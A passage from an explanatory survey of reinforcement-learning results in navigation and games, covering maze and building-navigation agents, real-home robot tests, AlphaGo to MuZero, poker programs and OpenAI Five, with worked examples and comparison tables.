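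In two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% and 42.6% of the time, no better than chance.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also had a ratio of about 1 when tested on ten of the 1,000 mazes it had trained on. With so many layouts, it apparently could neither recall a maze from training nor learn one quickly during a visit. That fits a limitation Mirowski and colleagues had acknowledged, that newly generated mazes would demand more rapid memory than their LSTM layers could provide.

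The study tested only one design, and its simplified agent lacked the original's speed input. A network with more memory might have done better. Still, the study shows that the high scores of 2016 were possible without any transferable ability to learn a new place.

### A conventional mapping program as the rival

The maze papers compared learning agents only with each other and with people. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) added a conventional robotics program to the comparison. The program estimates its position with a standard SLAM library, marks obstacles on a grid of 10-centimetre cells, plans the shortest route through cells not known to be blocked, and follows that route with simple rules for turning and moving. It plans again whenever the map changes.

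The task also differed from the mazes. In point-goal navigation, the agent starts in a building it has never seen and receives the direction and distance to its goal at every step. It has to get around walls and furniture and back out of dead ends, but it doesn't need to search for the goal or remember where it is.

The learned agent predicted how each action would affect its distance and direction to the target, then chose the one with the best prediction. It trained for 5 million steps, or 5.8 days of experience, and saw only its four most recent observations, so it had no long-term memory. In Matterport3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings, the conventional program reached 75% of its targets and the learned agent 47%. One person, using the same controls and only low-resolution colour images, reached 95%.

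Success rates don't account for detours, so navigation researchers also use success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. An agent that walks 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.8. SPL is the average score over all runs, and this section gives it as a percentage for the Matterport3D buildings.

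| Information available | Conventional program | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance to target only | 41% | 28% |
| The same plus colour images | 5% | 37% |
| The same plus colour images and depth | 70% | 46% |

The conventional program's advantage depended on a depth camera. With colour images alone, its SLAM software kept losing track of its position and the program almost always failed, while the learned agent did much better. But with colour images the learned agent still did worse than a program that walked straight towards the target without a camera. Many targets were evidently easy to reach, so this crude baseline was worth including.

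UNREAL had not done well in this setting either. Mishkin and colleagues reprint another team's result from the same simulator, in which UNREAL reached 20% of targets in medium-sized Matterport3D buildings. This figure is not comparable with UNREAL's 87% in Labyrinth, which is a percentage of a human game score, but a reader who knew only the Labyrinth result would hardly have expected such a low success rate.

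Mishkin and colleagues suggested that the learned agent did poorly because it lacked a suitable memory and may have needed more training. Runs of 8 to 10 million steps had brought no significant improvement, but they noted that some other systems trained for up to a billion steps.

### The effect of 500 times more experience

The second explanation was largely right. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced a fast simulator for scanned buildings, repeated the comparison with about 75 million steps of training, and the learned agent beat the SLAM program. The paper also tested agents on a different collection of buildings from the one they were trained on. Only the agents with depth cameras transferred well.

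In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) then trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps, 500 times as many as Mishkin and colleagues had used. A person taking one step per second would need 80 years to gather that much experience. The training took less than three days on 64 graphics processors.

The training system gives each processor its own copy of the network and four simulated buildings to practise in. Each copy collects up to 128 steps from each building and computes a correction to the weights. The system averages the corrections from all 64 processors and applies the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so once a set share of the processors has finished, the system stops the rest early and uses the steps they have collected.

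The agent also received rewards far more often than the maze agents did. Every step earned a reward equal to the reduction in walking distance to the target, in metres, minus 0.01. A 25-centimetre step along the shortest route earned 0.24, and a step away from the target earned a negative reward. The simulator computed these rewards from the building's actual layout, so the agent's training depended on that layout even though the agent did not see it.

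In unfamiliar test buildings, the agent with the most efficient routes reached 98.0% of its targets with an SPL of 0.948, within about 5% of a program that knows the shortest path. On a separate set of unfamiliar buildings, another version of the agent failed about once in 1,000 runs. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices, since following the shortest route through an unknown building requires guessing well at junctions. If so, performance would probably drop in buildings with unusual layouts.

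Besides more experience, a larger set of training buildings improved performance. Adding more scanned buildings, even poor-quality scans, raised the SPL on the validation buildings from 0.922 to 0.956. The agent reached 90% of its final performance early in training, after 100 million steps.

The results depended heavily on what the agent could sense:

- With a depth camera and a sensor for its position and heading, it reached 98.0% of targets.
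- With a colour camera and the same position sensor, it reached 97.7%, by less direct routes.
- With a colour camera and no position sensor, its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

Near-perfect navigation thus required constant, accurate knowledge of the agent's position relative to its target. Estimating position is half of what SLAM does, and here the simulator gave the agent its position. The task also did not require the agent to learn a new maze and find its way back to a place in it, as the test set by Dhiman and colleagues had.

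Some of the agent's learning carried over to other tasks. Wijmans and colleagues took an agent with a colour camera, removed its position sensor and trained it further on two new tasks, getting as far as possible from its starting point and visiting as many places as possible. It learned both much faster than an agent trained from scratch. Its visual layers were also more useful than layers trained to recognise objects in photographs. This transfer is better evidence of general skill than a high score on the original task, although each new task still needed its own training.

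Within a year, later results showed that the learned agent in the January 2019 comparison had struggled with point-goal navigation in simulation mainly because it lacked experience, not because learning was the wrong approach. This supports the optimistic reading of games, in which simple learning rules improve greatly with scale. The support is limited because the task that scale solved was easier in important respects than the one the maze agents had faced.

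### From simulated buildings to real homes

A simulator can leave out things that matter to a robot. Real motors are imprecise and wheels slip. *RoboTHOR* (2020), which introduces a platform for comparing simulated and real navigation, warns that training agents with perfectly predictable movements makes them perform worse. Simulated images also look different from real ones.

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, measured how much such differences matter. They put a wheeled robot in six homes it had never seen and asked it to find an object such as a bed, a toilet or a potted plant. This is harder than point-goal navigation because the robot doesn't know where the object is. They compared three programs over 60 runs each:

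- The **end-to-end** program uses one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements, as the maze agents did.
- The **classical** program detects objects, places them on a map and explores the nearest unexplored area until it sees the target.
- The **modular** program builds the same map but uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to look next, such as a likely spot for a couch. An ordinary planner then finds the route.

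The modular program succeeded in 90% of runs, up from 81% in simulation, and the classical one in 80%, up from 78%. The end-to-end program succeeded in 23%.

Before visiting all six homes, the researchers tried four versions of the end-to-end program in one home and in a digital copy of it. They ran each version ten times in the real home.

| Program | Simulation benchmark | Digital copy of the home | Real home |
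|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, standard training | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| … trained with the robot's own camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| … and object recognition trained on real images | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| … and no reinforcement learning, only imitation | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

Among the end-to-end versions, those that did better in simulation tended to do worse in the real home. Ten runs are few, and the last two versions differ by only two successes, but the version that did best in simulation never succeeded in the home. The table also shows that the paper's headline result, a fall from 77% to 23%, compares two different versions. The first version scored 77% in simulation, but the fourth was the one tested in the six homes. It had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell from 48% to 23%.

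Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end agent's weaker performance in real homes to the difference between simulated and real images. An object-recognition network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images. An end-to-end agent relies on such images at every step, so the errors accumulate. A map looks much the same whether its data come from a simulator or a house. The modular program's exploration policy took only the map as input, so what it learned in simulation could work in a real home.

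Reinforcement learning did help the most successful program, but only modestly. That program, the modular one, succeeded in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 48 for the classical program, and both relied on mapping and planning methods from conventional robotics. Both also needed object recognition, which came from a network trained on labelled photographs. The approach that had made the maze results look general, a single network going from pixels to actions, transferred worst.

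### Recent systems

Later work has kept some of this division of labour. *Visual Semantic Navigation with Real Robots* (2023) describes four runs of a learned system in a real home. The robot found a sofa in 69 actions and a chair in 36. It hit a couch on its way to a plant it had already seen from a distance, and it had trouble getting through a bathroom door without a collision on its way to a bed.

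*SEMNAV* (2025) gives an agent images that label each region by object type. Gervet and colleagues had recommended such abstractions because they hide much of the difference between simulated and real scenes. In one simulated run, the agent searched a whole floor for a television, then went upstairs and found one.

Navigation from the screen alone remains difficult in commercial games too. In *How Far Can We Go with Pixels Alone?*, Xu, Bugti and Verbrugge (2026) tested a program on levels from action games in the style of *Dark Souls*, without access to the game's maps or coordinates. The program uses a trained network to pick out doorways, corridors and other ways forward in the current image. It then follows hand-written rules to turn the camera towards the most promising one, walk the character ahead and try to recover if the character gets stuck. The program got through most of the required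 stretches but failed where the view was ambiguous or the camera was at an extreme angle. Xu and colleagues doubt that vision models of this kind, without explicit reasoning, will be a general solution on their own.

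## Go, chess and shogi: from AlphaGo to MuZero

The program that did best in real homes combined a learned policy with an ordinary planner. DeepMind's board-game programs also combine learning with planning, but their planner has an advantage over a robot's because the rules of a game fix exactly what each move does.

### Why Go was harder than chess

Two players of Go take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go offers far more moves at each turn than chess, and its games are longer. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put the typical length at about 150 moves, compared with 80 in chess. Go therefore has roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, and chess has roughly 10^124.

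No computer could search either tree to the end, so size can't be the whole explanation. Chess programs such as Deep Blue also relied on hand-written evaluation functions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 championship for chess engines. Its programmers listed features of a position, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move and how safe the king is. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. It also used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. If the opponent can answer a move by winning the program's queen, and the program has already found a better move, it doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies.

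Such a list is much harder to write for Go. All stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive. A fight that starts fifty moves later may decide that. Alpha-beta search had therefore not been effective in Go. Monte Carlo tree search needed no such list because it played positions out to the end and counted wins, but those counts were often a poor guide to who was ahead.

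### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one neural network to pick out the few moves worth considering and another to judge a position without playing it out.

AlphaGo was first trained to imitate experts. Its 13-layer policy network learned to predict the expert's move in each of some 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, too slow for playing thousands of games to the end. So the researchers also trained a much simpler rollout policy, which matched the expert's move 24.2% of the time but needed only 2 microseconds.

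A copy of the policy network then improved by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training adjusted the network's weights for every move of every game:

change in weights ∝ z × ∇ log p(a|s)

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave the move it played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Training makes every move by the winner slightly more likely and every move by the loser slightly less likely, including the loser's good moves. Over many games such errors tend to cancel out. The improved network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

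Finally, DeepMind trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. It first used complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. The researchers then generated 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a separate game. After training on these, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

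### How the search combines the networks

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation walks down a tree of possible moves, and at every position s it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives to the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P and few trials. It shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

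When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the rollout policy plays the game out to a result z. AlphaGo uses their average, ½v + ½z, to update Q and N for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move with the most trials.

Suppose that 100 simulations have tried three moves and that c is 1:

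| Move | P | Trials | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

The next simulation tries A. If the value network rates the resulting position at −0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the average is −0.7, and A's mean result falls from 0.20 to 0.189. A's total is now 0.263 and B's is 0.271, so the following simulation tries B. The search rarely tries move C.

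Silver and colleagues found that the imitating network supplied better values of P than the stronger self-play network did. They attributed this to people considering a range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. The finished AlphaGo program therefore relied on the human games at every move, not just as a starting point. The version that averaged the evaluations from the value network and rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

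### The matches with Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and DeepMind then arranged a formal match with Fan Hui, the European champion. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, AlphaGo won all five games on the full board without a handicap, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. No program had beaten a professional on those terms before, and observers had thought this was at least a decade away. However, Fan Hui held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, so the match did not show how AlphaGo would do against the best players.

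Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, DeepMind enlarged both of its networks, trained them for longer, and trained the value network on fast games played by the whole program instead of the policy network alone. This version won 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, with two-hour time controls. Lee won only the fourth game, after AlphaGo had already secured the match. The results establish that AlphaGo belonged at the top level, but five games are too few to estimate its margin well. A player with only a 60% chance of winning each game would win at least four out of five about a third of the time.

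Later results removed most of that doubt. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. A University of Alberta timeline gives the same score but dates the match to March.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

Later in 2017 DeepMind published a version that started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the expert games, the handcrafted board features and the rollouts. They also replaced the two networks with one that gives both the move probabilities p and the estimate v.

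This network learns from its own search. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of trials that each move receives forms a list of search probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The squared term moves the estimate towards the actual result, and the middle term moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave move B a probability of 0.30 and the search used 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on B, training moves the network's probability towards 0.70. The next search starts from better probabilities and so finds better moves again.

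AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated that version 100–0 under the time controls of the Seoul match. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said the result suggests that reinforcement learning can perform much better than methods that rely on human expertise. The 100–0 score alone is weak support for this, because DeepMind had also changed the network design. In separate tests, a newer type of network borrowed from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600.

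A more careful comparison supports Singh's view, though. The researchers trained an identical network to predict human moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master provides a second comparison because it used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features. In Go, self-play soon overcame the early advantage of learning from human games, but this depended on a simulator that could produce millions of correctly scored games in three days.

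AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer others that professionals had not known. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners are taught about them early. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it.

The finished program still needed search. In a tournament among Go programs, the large version was rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

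### AlphaZero: the same method for chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero still had facts about Go built in. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so the program trained on eight versions of each. DeepMind had also designed it for games that always have a winner and tuned its search settings for Go. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

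There were reasons to doubt that this would work. The network's filters detect the same local patterns everywhere on the board. That suits Go, whose rules are the same at every point, but it suits chess less well, because a pawn moves only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board. Earlier chess programs using Monte Carlo tree search had also been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search.

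Silver and colleagues suggest that the neural network worked well with Monte Carlo tree search because the search averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. With alpha-beta search, which picks out extreme values, one bad error can decide the move. The network also makes AlphaZero's search far more selective. In its first match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

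| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
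| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

Elmo was the computer shogi champion of 2017. The AlphaZero figures come from the 2017 preprint. The version published in *Science* a year later reports a 13-day training run for Go, after which AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, with thousands of chips running at once and completing nearly 1,400 games every second. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero needed no human expertise beyond the rules, but it needed far more practice than any person gets.

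### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The match with Stockfish attracted the most criticism. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran 64 threads with 1 gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined. Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute prevented Stockfish from saving time for critical moves, and that the memory was too small for so many threads. They also pointed out that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish without a library of opening moves, and that the two programs ran on very different hardware.

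DeepMind played a much longer match for the *Science* paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the results, counting a draw as half a point.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
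| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the engine championship |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Equivalent Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |

AlphaZero also won further matches by a large margin against the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, since it was only half as large under tournament conditions, though draws may also be more common when both programs have longer to think. The later matches still suggest that AlphaZero was the stronger program.

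The unbeaten record of 2017 was also less impressive than it looked, because AlphaZero lost 24 of the 1,200 further games that Silver and colleagues report in the same preprint. These games started from twelve common human openings, and AlphaZero won 290 of them.

The hardware objection is hard to settle because Stockfish can't use the specialised chips that AlphaZero runs on, and there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of computing power. AlphaZero still won when Silver and colleagues gave it a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which suggests its lead did not depend on a small hardware advantage. However, DeepMind ran all these matches itself.

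The result is still evidence of a general method, even if one discounts the margin heavily. A procedure devised for Go, with no knowledge of chess strategy, had at least matched a program that benefited from decades of specialised work.

### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search depends on the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. Outside games there is rarely a program that does this perfectly. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a model that MuZero learns. It has three parts:

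s₀ = h(recent observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The function h turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers, s₀. To evaluate an action a, the search applies g, which gives a predicted reward r and a new list representing the situation that follows. The function f then gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search works on these lists without reconstructing the future boards.

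For training, the program takes five consecutive moves from a recorded game and feeds them through g, one after another. At each step it compares the predicted policy, value and reward with the search probabilities, result and reward from the recorded game. The numbers only have to support good predictions, not describe the board, so the model can leave out details that make no difference to the outcome.

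MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its learned model was also accurate enough for long searches. In Go, searching with this model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training.

The paper's statement that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules needs some qualification. MuZero received a list of legal moves for the actual position on the board. It had no such list for positions further down the search tree, but it learned not to suggest illegal moves there because they never occurred in its training games. Although MuZero could plan without a simulator, it needed an ordinary implementation of the rules to run those training games and determine the winners.

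Planning contributed less to MuZero's high average scores on Atari than to its play in Go. Longer searches improved scores only slightly, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the policy network played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari. Search did help during training. The same network learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score when they trained it with Q-learning, the method behind DQN.

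### What remained specific to each game

By 2019, DeepMind's programs no longer needed expert games, handcrafted features or the game's rules inside the search, and they were no longer restricted to Go. Playing strength rose or held steady with each change. People still had to specify how each game's positions and moves were encoded. AlphaZero receives a position as a stack of grids, each the size of the board. One grid might mark the player's knights with ones and all other squares with zeros. The program then assigns a probability to each move in a fixed list.

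| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Grids describing the position | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Entries in the list of moves | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Special information | None | Castling rights, repetitions, moves without progress | Captured pieces, repetitions |

The 4,672 chess entries come from 73 types of move from each of the 64 squares: 56 for moves in straight lines, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Making this list requires knowledge of the rules, but the list doesn't indicate which moves are good. Its form also mattered little, since training was slightly slower and the final strength almost the same when Silver and colleagues used a plain list of moves for chess and shogi instead.

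MuZero needed game-specific inputs. In chess it received the last 100 positions instead of 8, so that it could predict draws correctly. For Atari it used 32 colour frames and the accompanying actions, ran 50 simulations per search instead of 800, and handled rewards and values differently because Atari scores vary widely.

Each game also had its own training run, which began from random weights. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go at all, because a Go position doesn't fit its input. Learning chess didn't make learning shogi any quicker, since nothing passed from one network to the other. AlphaZero and MuZero, like DQN, were general methods for training networks that each played a single game.

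Those methods also covered a limited range of problems. In Go, chess and shogi, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. MuZero's model predicts a single next situation for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events to future work. They also noted that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

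## Poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2: hidden information, teams and match conditions

In poker, each player holds cards that the others can't see. StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide most of the map, and their players act in real time instead of taking turns. A game can involve thousands of decisions, and in Dota 2 each side is a team of five.

### Bluffing and regret

A toy version of poker shows why ordinary search fails when cards are hidden. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Anna's card is an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Ben always has a king. Anna can check, so that they compare cards immediately, or bet another chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by matching the bet. When they compare cards, the higher card wins.

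Anna can safely bet with every ace. With a queen, she loses one chip if she checks. If she bluffs by betting, she wins one chip when Ben folds and loses two when he calls.

Ben can't look ahead from his current position to decide whether to call, because the right choice depends on what Anna would have done with the other card. If she never bluffs, calling always loses him two chips. If she bets with every queen, calling breaks even on average, while folding loses him a chip.

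In the solution, Anna bluffs with a third of her queens and Ben calls two-thirds of her bets. Anna's queen then loses one chip on average whether she bluffs or checks, and Ben loses one on average whether he calls or folds. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its most damaging opponent.

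Regret minimisation finds such a balance through self-play. After each round, the program calculates each action's regret, which is what that action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy minus what the program's own mixture of actions earned. It adds up each action's regrets over all rounds and chooses its next mixture in proportion to the positive totals. This table shows Anna's decisions with a queen, while Ben adjusts his calling by the same rule.

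| Round | Anna bluffs | Ben calls | Bluffing earns | Checking earns | Her mixture earns | Total regret: bluff | Total regret: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −2 | −1 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 1 |

In round 4 Anna stops bluffing, and some rounds later Ben starts to fold. The mixtures keep changing, but their averages over many rounds approach one-third and two-thirds. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies the rule to every decision in a game, giving more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's play are likely to produce.

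### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Researchers' main test was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player game, each player has two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and bets can be any size up to a player's whole stack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the game's size at more than 10^160 decision points, comparable to Go. Earlier programs grouped similar hands and bets until about 10^14 situations remained, ran CFR on that smaller game, and looked up their moves during play.

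The grouping made these programs weak. In 2015 one of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable margin. Four other programs of this type could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g to an opponent designed to exploit them, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 750.

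DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It keeps track of how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and of what the opponent could expect to win with each hand. It then runs CFR on only the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play. In the toy game, the value of Ben's king depended on how often Anna bluffed, so DeepStack's network needs the probabilities of both players' hands as input. It returns a value for every hand each player might hold. The network learned from about 11 million randomly generated situations and no human games.

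Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more accurate and CFR runs for longer. The proof doesn't cover the version that played people, which considered only a few bet sizes so that it could act within five seconds. However, the test that had exposed weaknesses in the older programs found no way to exploit this version.

The second major program, Libratus, used a precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), its solver always had to work through to the end of the hand, which took too long early on. In the second half, Libratus repeatedly calculated a more detailed strategy during play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows how such a program can respond to a bet size missing from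 its precomputed strategy by solving the rest of the hand again, instead of rounding the bet to the nearest size in that strategy. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm extended the combination of precomputed strategy and search to six players with Pluribus.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 mbb/g |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 147 mbb/g |
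| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 mbb/g |

DeepStack's margin, which includes a correction for lucky cards, is the largest, but its opponents had the least reason to play their best. They were self-described professionals who could play up to four games at once, and only the top three won prizes. Just 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb/g, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm call Libratus the first AI to defeat top humans at the game, which is reasonable given who each program played, although DeepStack's match ended a month before Libratus's began.

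Pluribus's result is the least certain, because its margin of 48 mbb/g had a standard error of 25. Its success is still notable because the theory is weaker with six players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

The poker programs share their main components, self-play and search, with AlphaGo, and DeepStack also has a learned value function. Researchers had to redesign each component to handle hidden information, so poker is evidence that the ideas were general, but not that any existing program was general.

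### How OpenAI trained a Dota 2 team

In Dota 2, each of the five players on a team controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, built by the AI laboratory OpenAI, acts 7.5 times per second, so it takes about 20,000 steps per game, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five works. At every step, the game engine sends it about 16,000 values, such as the position and health of each visible unit. Five copies of one network, with 159 million weights, control the five heroes. Each copy has its own LSTM memory, far larger than that of the maze agents, and an extra input that identifies its hero. The network picks an action, such as moving or casting a spell, and a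 target for it, without using tree search.

Winning or losing after 20,000 steps gives a learner little guidance, so the developers also rewarded events that players consider good, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. They also had to decide how far teammates should share rewards, and used a setting τ that they called team spirit:

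hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values helped heroes learn individual skills at first, and the highest value matches the real aim of winning as a team.

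The learning rule refines the actor-critic method from the maze experiments. The program played 80% of its training games against its current self and the other 20% against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had stopped using. Training took 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI altered the network or the game more than twenty times without restarting training. Engineers transferred the old weights to the new network so that it initially played as well as before. They switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the program's most important match.

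Several parts of the system depended on human knowledge of the game. Hand-written rules determined which items the heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities, and people chose the extra rewards. The extra rewards were not strictly necessary. In a smaller experiment, a program rewarded only for winning or losing learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-coded opponent consistently.

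Berner and colleagues suggest that the same methods could solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams if a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. Few tasks outside games meet that condition.

### The match with OG and the public games

OpenAI Five never played the unrestricted version of Dota 2. It could handle 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit. Its record against professional teams improved steadily under these limits.

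| Date | Opponent | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends, at The International | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The limit on heroes probably hurt OG more than it might seem. Before a game, the teams take turns choosing heroes, and these choices matter a great deal. With 17 heroes, there are about 4.9 million possible pairings of two teams. OpenAI Five had estimated its chance of winning in each, and a search program used those estimates to choose its heroes. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairings, far too many to list. In the first game, the program's estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. If that estimate was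 sound, OG was already at a disadvantage before play began.

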